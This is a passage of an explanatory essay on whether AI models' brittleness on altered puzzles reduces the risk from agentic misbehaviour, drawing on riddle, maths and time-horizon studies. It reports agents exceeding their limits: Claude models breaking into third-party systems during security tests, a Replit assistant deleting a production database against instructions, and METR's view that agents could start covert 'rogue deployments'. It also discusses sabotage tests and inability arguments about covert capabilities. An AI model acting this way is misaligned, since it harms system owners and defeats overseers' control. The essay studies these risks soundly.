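# Does brittle reasoning on perturbed problems lower the risk from agentic misbehaviour?

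## What is the claim that unreliable reasoning makes AI agents safer?

The claim is that AI agents could not do anything very dangerous because their reasoning is so easily thrown off. An agent is a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and code, acting through tools over many steps, for example by running code or browsing. Agents have deleted data that their instructions told them to leave alone, and some have broken into the computers of outside organisations. How much worse the harm could get depends partly on how well the underlying models reason. Models that finish long and difficult pieces of work still stumble when someone changes a small detail of a familiar problem.

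*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 30 riddles from the internet and on versions with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was correct 97.7% of the time on the originals and 34.6% on the altered versions. Human volunteers did better on the altered versions, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals. The models had to answer without the extended reasoning that many of them can do first, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 86% of the altered riddles right.

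The same model built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 Opus 4.6 agents to work on it without internet access. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The agents had a lot of help. Carlini put most of the effort into tests that told them when they had gone wrong, and they got stuck on Linux until they could check their output against an existing compiler. The model's riddle answers were scored without any such checks beforehand.

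Newer models show a milder form of the same contrast. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. It is therefore unclear how much a model's wrong answer to a question about a cowboy should lower estimates of the harm it could do with access to a server.

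### The terms

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a problem or instruction, such as new names, an irrelevant sentence or an altered condition. Some perturbations don't change the right response. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" ask for the same thing, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases like these to test agents. Other perturbations, like the cowboy's Monday, change the right answer, so a model that repeats the old one is wrong. The benchmark *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) contains 149 perturbations of this second kind, made to 25 well-known logic puzzles.

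Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that would hardly affect a competent person. The definition compares models with people because a harder problem should lower anyone's score. Removing the trick from a riddle made it easier for the human volunteers, so the models' drop in performance counts as brittleness.

Agentic misbehaviour is defined broadly here as harmful or unauthorised action by an agent, whether it comes from error, recklessness or a wrong aim. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The owner lost the data whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for preventing similar cases.

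Capability is what a model can do when it tries under good conditions, and propensity is how often it does something when it has the chance. An agent that could break into a server but almost never tries has high capability and low propensity. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a similar division between means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards).

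Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as separate from capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range of work. Across the 15 models they tested, gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A low reliability score therefore does not by itself limit what a model can do on a good run.

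### Sensitivity, variation and consistent error

Arguments about danger often treat "unreliable" as one property. It covers at least three, and they have different consequences for harm.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many examples of sensitivity to the input, where models give different results when a prompt is reworded without changing its logic or when the same facts appear in a different order.

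Because chance plays a part in how a model produces text, an agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next with identical instructions. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the score measures only consistency.

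In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate consistent error, meaning the same mistake run after run, from variation between runs. They do this by splitting total error into squared bias and variance, a standard method in statistics. On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to settle on one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to scatter among the options. They define error-incoherence as variance's share of total error. It is 0 for a model that always errs in the same way and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

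The riddle results combine sensitivity to the input with consistent error. A change of a few words produced the failures, but the failures had a pattern: in 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had gone looking for a trick that was no longer there. Asking again would not be much of a cure for that. It would help an agent whose failures come from chance, and two measures capture by how much. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, then

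pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on half its attempts has a 0.94 chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@k) and a 0.06 chance of succeeding all four times (pass^k). Pass@k is the relevant measure when a harm needs only one success and failed tries carry no penalty, while pass^k fits a harm that any single failure would prevent.

The formulas don't fit real agents exactly, because an agent's chance of success differs from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it completed tasks that take a skilled person that long about half the time. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose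 that it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group. Its average success rate would again be 0.5, but on a task picked at random, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 0.65 instead of 0.94, and the chance of four successes would be 0.35 instead of 0.06. The average success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could achieve by persisting.

### The reassuring argument

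Researchers seldom write the argument out in full. The podcast host Rob Wiblin comes close in summarising a test by David Rein, who worked inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses that its own models could exploit. There were several, but frontier models turned out to be "comically bad at key parts of the process", and so could not do meaningful damage for now. As a general argument from brittleness, the claim runs like this:

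1. Serious harm by an agent takes a long chain of correct steps.
2. Models fail when small details of a familiar problem change.
3. Real situations always differ in some details from the situations in training.
4. So a harmful plan will sooner or later meet a detail that makes the agent fail, and the plan will collapse.

The argument from brittleness is attractive because it assumes nothing about the agent's aims. On this argument, even an agent with a thoroughly bad aim would be too unreliable to carry it out. This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it could not carry out the harm even if it tried. AI developers also use inability arguments. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the case for low risk from misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a judgement about what models can do in high-stakes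 settings. The argument from brittleness is more ambitious because it depends on inferring inability from how models handle altered puzzles, and that inference requires every one of the argument's premises.

Some harms take few steps. Deleting a database, for example, can take a single command. For harms that need a long chain of steps, the relevant evidence is how long models can keep going without a fatal mistake, and that evidence has changed quickly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on long versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and that they failed at about the same point even when given the solution procedure. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*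 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

The premise about small changes has the most direct support. Besides the riddles, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that every model in its comparison did much better on well-known puzzles than on altered versions with obvious answers. But most of these tests ask for a single answer to a single question. The argument is about agents, which can look things up and try again, so it also matters how they cope with reworded instructions and awkward tools.

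Real situations differ from training, but they may not differ in ways that stop an agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. This large gap between the described situation and the actual one did not stop the attacks. One of the four cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that does so badly on the altered riddles.

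Finally, the step from failure to collapse depends on the agent being unable to notice and repair a mistake. Carlini's agents repeatedly broke working code, but the tests let them fix much of it. An agent trying to stay hidden may not get such feedback, and its first mistake may set off an alarm. METR assessed AI agents inside four leading developers in early 2026 and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

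### Two rival answers

The argument also assumes that a plan does no harm before it fails. One rival answer rejects this and holds that unreliability changes the kind of harm to expect. During the compiler project, one agent accidentally ran a command that shut down its own control loop, which ended its run. The Replit assistant mistakenly deleted someone's database. Neither mistake required a long plan, and the second was more serious because of what the agent had access to. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason and act, the larger the share of their error that comes from variation between runs. They therefore predict some "industrial accidents" and less consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

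A defender of the reassuring argument can accept all this and still defend much of the original conclusion. An agent that fails by accident does not try to hide the failure or gather resources for another attempt, so accident-prone agents might well be less dangerous than competent agents with bad aims. How reassuring this is depends on how much damage a single mistake can do and on whether consistent errors become rare in absolute terms. They may not, even if a larger share of errors is random.

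The other rival answer is that unreliability makes harm harder to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers in aviation and nuclear power prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. A brittle model may fail a test of some dangerous skill because of the wording, then succeed when a user phrases the task another way. It may also behave well throughout testing and badly after release. Averages can hide this unpredictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look fine. Testing many wordings with repeated runs to measure the spread of results makes a brittle model more predictable, to the extent that the tests cover the conditions the agent will meet.

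The three answers can all be partly true, since a brittle agent might carry out fewer elaborate plans, cause more accidents and be harder to predict. But they lead people to interpret the same result differently. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage ten times in a test and succeeds once. Someone who thinks brittleness makes agents safer would focus on the nine failures. Someone who expects accidents would check what the agent damaged in those nine runs before it failed. Someone who doubts that the result carries over to other conditions would reword the task, change the tools and run the test again before trusting the one-in-ten figure.

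## How badly do altered problems still trip up language models?

The effect depends on the model and the kind of change. Small models that anyone can download and run often get a school maths problem wrong after someone writes "$5" as "5 dollars". The strongest models in recent studies usually lose only a few percentage points when a problem is paraphrased, but they can do much worse on a familiar puzzle with a changed condition. Only one recent study included impossible questions, and three of the four models it tested almost never objected to them.

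### Four kinds of change

Rewording a problem changes its wording but not its meaning. If Maya buys four notebooks at $5 each, she spends $20, and the answer stays the same if Maya becomes Omar or "$5" becomes "5 dollars". An agent encounters this kind of change whenever a different colleague writes its instructions, perhaps hastily and with typos.

One way to alter a problem is to add an irrelevant clause, a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In a well-known example from 2024, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. An agent might make a similar mistake if a bug report mentioned a new office printer, and start changing the printer settings.

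Language models sometimes give the usual answer to a familiar puzzle when a changed condition has made it wrong. In the usual version of one puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight equally likely patterns, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a version from *PHANTOM RECALL*, all the ants go clockwise, so the chance is 0, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. The new wording was awkward (the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction"), and one model explained that it had taken this to mean picking a direction at random, as a person might. An agent could make a similar mistake by restarting a server as part of a routine update when its instructions say that this server must stay online.

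A question with an impossible premise has no right answer. Suppose a box contains 12 eggs, and Sam takes out 15 and sells them for $2 each. How much does Sam earn? Multiplying 15 by 2 is easy, but a good response would point out that nobody can take 15 eggs out of a box of 12. An agent faces a similar problem if it is told to restore a database from last night's backup when no backup ran last night. A competent administrator would stop and ask. An agent that went ahead anyway might copy a much older version over the current data and report that the job was done.

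A good score on one kind of altered problem doesn't guarantee a good score on another. A model that always repeated the standard answer would do well on problems that were reworded or given irrelevant clauses, but badly on those with changed conditions or impossible premises. A model that treated every new detail as important would have the opposite problem.

### Rewording and irrelevant detail

Many of these studies use GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers. The kiwi problem comes from that paper. Adding a single clause that seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. That was the worst result among models that are now at least two years old, so it is a poor guide to current ones.

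*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems with a wider range of changes. A language model generated altered versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks removed those that changed the numbers or the meaning, leaving 4,473 tests. The strongest of the four models was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which got 98% of the original problems right. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, it reached 96.5% on paraphrases, 98.9% on misspelt text and 96.6% on problems with irrelevant sentences. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. Phi4-mini, a small open model, was unaffected by irrelevant sentences but fell from 72% to 47% on misspelt text.

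Small models did worse in *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), which paired 677 GSM8K problems with versions that had new names or differently written numbers. A flip meant that a model got the original right and the altered version wrong. The three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), flipped on 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs. New names caused flips on 18% to 27% of the relevant pairs. Rewritten numbers caused flips on 40% to 63%, though a competent person would hardly notice the difference between "60%" and "60 percent". These rates leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less.

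Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of frontier models on altered problems, *Brittlebench*. They changed questions from well-known benchmarks in ways that kept the meaning, and checked samples to confirm that the answers stayed the same. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

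| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Because each figure is for the worst change of its type, a typical change would do less harm. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning. Still, typing and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score almost as much as they lowered the scores of much smaller models. Asking it to reason step by step only reduced its average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4 across three of the most damaging types of error.

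Romanou and colleagues also report a brittleness score, which is easy to misread. For each question and each version of it, they record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then split the variance of these results in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A model can score high while making very few errors, because the score measures a share of the variance, not the share of answers that rewording changes. Suppose a model gets 98 out of 100 questions right in every version, and the other two right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 99%. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the variance within questions averages 0.005, so the brittleness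 score is about 0.5. Each test also ran only once, so the score includes some variation that would have appeared without any rewording.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses from typing errors in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When one word in ten had a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, the model's average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. With reasoning turned off, it fell less, from 90.8% to 81.5%. This seems to conflict with o4-mini's near-perfect score on misspelt text. The results may differ partly because Golsefid's checks kept numbers intact, while damaged numbers dominated the maths failures that Zhu and colleagues analysed. A person may also be unable to recover a price garbled by a typing error, and in that case a model's wrong answer isn't a sign of brittleness.

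Frontier models did very well on a stranger test. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from a difficult American school maths competition and scrambled the text in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order or winding the sentences through a grid. Nearly all the prompts explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models lost about half of their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to trick it. Such a refusal is weak evidence of what the model can do, since the same request in ordinary English might well succeed.

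None of these studies tested models released after the first months of 2026, so the figures may already overstate the problem. Even if they are still accurate, they weaken the premise that small differences between training and the real world will reliably stop an agent. An agent whose model scores three points lower on reworded problems will usually carry on as before.

### Changed conditions and impossible premises

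Changing the conditions of a familiar puzzle lowers accuracy more. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the strongest commercial models scored almost perfectly on the original puzzles. On the 149 altered versions, OpenAI's o3 did best of the 11 models with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored only 29.5%. Larger models did not reliably do better, since a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.7%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

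In one old riddle, a prisoner must choose between a fire, a group of assassins and lions that have not eaten for three years. The right choice is the lions, because they are dead. In the altered version, the lions have gone only three days without food. One model still chose them, arguing that after three days they would be "dead or extremely weak". It had evidently registered the new number, because it repeated it, but it misstated how three days without food affects lions to fit the old answer.

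Reasoning before answering helps with this kind of change. o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o did not, while the reverse happened on only three. These are different models, so reasoning can't explain the whole gap, but the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude also scored 10 and 8 percentage points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. A prompt telling models to read the problem twice and make no assumptions about missing information raised the scores of the five open models by between 5 and 10 points, but four of them still scored below 40%.

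These models are from May 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, the best evidence is the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 got 43% of the altered riddles right, somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the low scores are a fair measure of their immediate answers but probably underestimate how well they would do with extended reasoning. An agent on a long task can normally reason at length, although it may not do so on a step that looks routine.

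Models failed most uniformly on questions with impossible premises. Golsefid included five kinds of unanswerable question and had another language model judge whether each response recognised the problem. The four models noticed missing essential information in 92% to 95% of cases. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini noticed impossible premises in only 7% or 8% of cases, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi4-mini, a small model, noticed them in 47%. The prompt asked for a final number, which discourages objections and may partly explain these failures. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models still objected to missing information under the same prompt.

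Golsefid also left some problems unchanged and added instructions that conflicted with them, ranging from a mild suggestion to a command presented as coming from an administrator. All four models eventually fell below 80% of their normal accuracy, but the two strongest did so only at the most forceful level. Obedience at that level is less clearly a reasoning failure, because in a real workplace an administrator may be entitled to overrule an earlier instruction, and an agent has to work out whether the message is genuine.

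This evidence offers little reassurance about agents. A model that stumbles over a garbled number may fail to finish a harmful task, but one that overlooks an impossible premise carries on when it should stop. If it has access to real systems, it could cause harm that a more careful agent would avoid.

### Why do small changes have such large effects?

One explanation is that models recall the answer to the famous version of a problem. Fascendini and colleagues tested this by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorization interferes with solving altered riddles. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still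 solved most of them, so a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always give the stock answer to the altered version.

Recall is also hard to separate from other causes of error. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered 53 translation puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found that frontier models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the altered text. The models may have memorised the published solutions, or they may have filled the gaps with patterns from widely spoken languages, and the study does not establish which. Song and colleagues argue more generally that training a model to predict the next word rewards it for completing common patterns, which makes it harder to suppress a usual response when the context calls for another one.

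A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Han and colleagues used this technique to find where errors begin in their three small models. For each pair of problems, they recorded the first layer at which the original and the altered version led to different predictions. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, this was layer 9.1 on average for the pairs that flipped and layer 11.6 for the rest. The other two models showed the same pattern. The difference then tended to grow from layer to layer in the pairs that flipped, but stayed small in the stable pairs.

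They next tried copying the internal state from the original problem into the run on the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, in three in Mistral-7B, and in none in Qwen2.5-7B. A repair that works on one model may therefore do nothing for another, even though the failures look alike in the models' outputs. How early the predictions diverge only weakly predicts which problems will flip, and it doesn't explain why some small differences grow and others fade. These patterns may not hold in models many times larger.

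A third explanation is distraction. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. Zhu and colleagues found that a typing error breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, which draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the rest. Making the model ignore the fragments lowered accuracy on maths problems by up to a further 31 points, because the model had been using them to work out the intended word. Correcting the attention alone did not help either. Only restoring both the attention and the original words recovered a substantial part of the loss, and this failed in one of the four models.

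A model's own earlier work can also distract it. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated maths problems in one go and scored only the last. Open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of earlier solutions grew, while commercial models lost less accuracy. This test is closer to an agent's situation than a misspelt question, since an agent may work through pages of its own notes and results before it reaches an important decision.

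### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about whether such failures reveal a basic limit began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, reported that models' performance collapsed on long puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Shojaee and colleagues asked for the complete list of moves and counted any illegal move as a failure.

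Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself caused much of the collapse. The longest lists would not fit within the models' output limits, and models sometimes said that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for fifteen discs, models did well. Lawsen also objected to a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study marked models as failing when they did not find one.

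Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models coped with solvable river crossings of more than 100 pairs, so the objection about unsolvable puzzles was right. The objection about output limits was only partly right, because models still began to struggle with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs when they could work through it in stages, which makes output limits matter much less.

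The Tower of Hanoi with eight discs takes 255 moves. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the puzzle only about 8% of the time (0.99^255 ≈ 0.08), so it could understand the puzzle and still fail through occasional slips. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle is a more realistic test for an agent, because an agent can write a program, run it and look at the result. The original finding is still relevant to tasks where an agent must take many steps without a tool that does them reliably or a way to check them.

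Whether a mistake ruins a solution depends on whether the model builds on it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models half-finished solutions to maths problems and planted mistakes in some of them, such as "9 × 4 = 15". The smallest models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy because they tended to build on the mistake, while larger models lost far less. Changing units partway through a solution, for example from minutes to seconds, still caused mid-sized models some trouble. A large model's long plan is therefore less fragile than the failures of small models would suggest.

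### Do people fail on such changes too?

People fail on some altered problems too. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most answered "two" even though they knew the ark was Noah's. A model makes a similar mistake when it does the arithmetic on an impossible premise. Song and colleagues list several other weaknesses that models share with people, such as giving too much weight to the information that comes first.

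Few perturbation studies give people the same questions, so it is hard to say how much of a model's performance loss counts as brittleness. Fascendini and colleagues did, with 100 adults who each answered six riddles without a time limit. People tended to take the original riddles too literally, whereas most of the models expected tricks that weren't there. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the volunteers on both the original and the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick is sensible, because almost every question on the internet that sounds like a riddle is one, but most of the models kept expecting one even when the wording ruled it out.

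Those models struggled with the questions that people found easy. Someone supervising an agent may therefore check the steps that look difficult but approve, without checking, an obvious-looking step in which the agent is about to apply the usual answer to an unusual case.

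## How do the same models finish work that takes people hours or days?

Agents get through long tasks mainly by finding and fixing their mistakes, and they do this best when a test or an error message quickly reveals a mistake. A model answering an altered riddle usually gets one try, but an agent writing a program can finish even if many of its steps were wrong. How far an agent gets therefore depends heavily on the feedback available, whether the task is useful or harmful.

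### Measuring a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, for example, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. An agent then attempts each task in six separate runs, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

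The next step is to fit a curve that links task length to success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's original version, in which p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The time horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success p is 0.5. The log-odds of success are then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A more capable agent has a longer horizon because its curve sits higher.

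The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about an hour for the best models of March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, current models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

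These hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR also points out that the professionals come to each task with little background, so a 27-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in 27 hours than to several days of an experienced employee's work. Repeating independent pieces of work doesn't make a task longer by this measure, so solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

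Models did worse on tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples from the November update. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It's hard to see how a design could be above the bar and still not useful, but by either account the models are far worse at designing tests than at coding.

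### How firm are these numbers?

The estimates became much less certain in early 2026, when models began to outgrow METR's older tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 older tasks had no valid timing from the hired professionals.

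METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, tested how much this matters. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together.

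If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its trend would understate the true growth in horizons. Those people would finish faster than a typical professional, so the harder tasks would look too short and the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Between about two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured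 horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks, so a future doubling might represent more or less progress than an earlier one.

Dividing the 27-hour horizon by 2.3 still leaves almost 12 hours, and at the current pace a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress. The 50% success rate is a more serious limitation for anyone who needs a dependable agent. In METR's original paper, horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long. If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of about 5.4 hours, and extending the same curve to 99% would give about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is only an illustration, as METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

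### Compounding error

The arithmetic behind the Tower of Hanoi example applies to any task that a single mistake would ruin. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

With 1,000 steps it would be about 0.00004. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it.)

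Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same assumptions to reach a more optimistic conclusion. They asked how many steps H an agent can complete with a chance of success s, if p is its accuracy on each step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement that would barely show up on a short test makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. This is one reason agents can quickly become able to complete long tasks even when their scores on short questions have almost stopped rising.

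Defenders of the argument from brittleness can also use the formula. If unfamiliar details lowered an agent's accuracy from 99.9% to 99% on every step, its range would shrink from 693 steps to 69. That drop of less than one percentage point is smaller than most of the losses researchers have found on reworded problems. A model that answers altered questions well one at a time could still fail at a long plan if it never corrects its mistakes.

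If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting mistake. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

More generally, with an error rate e on each step, a share r of errors repaired, and n steps, the chance of finishing is

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

Repairing nine errors in ten therefore has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Repair at that rate also offsets the loss from brittleness in the example above, returning an agent with 99% accuracy to 693 steps. The calculation assumes that a repair takes only time and that the mistake does no permanent damage first. This is usually true of a mistake in a draft program, but not of deleting the only copy of a file.

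Real tasks don't fit a constant error rate very well. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it was about five times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. If success depended only on the length of the task and each run was independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. This fits GPT-5's split between tasks it always completed and tasks it never did, and it means many failures come from something about the particular task.

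### Can models carry out long tasks without help?

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had no decisions to make.

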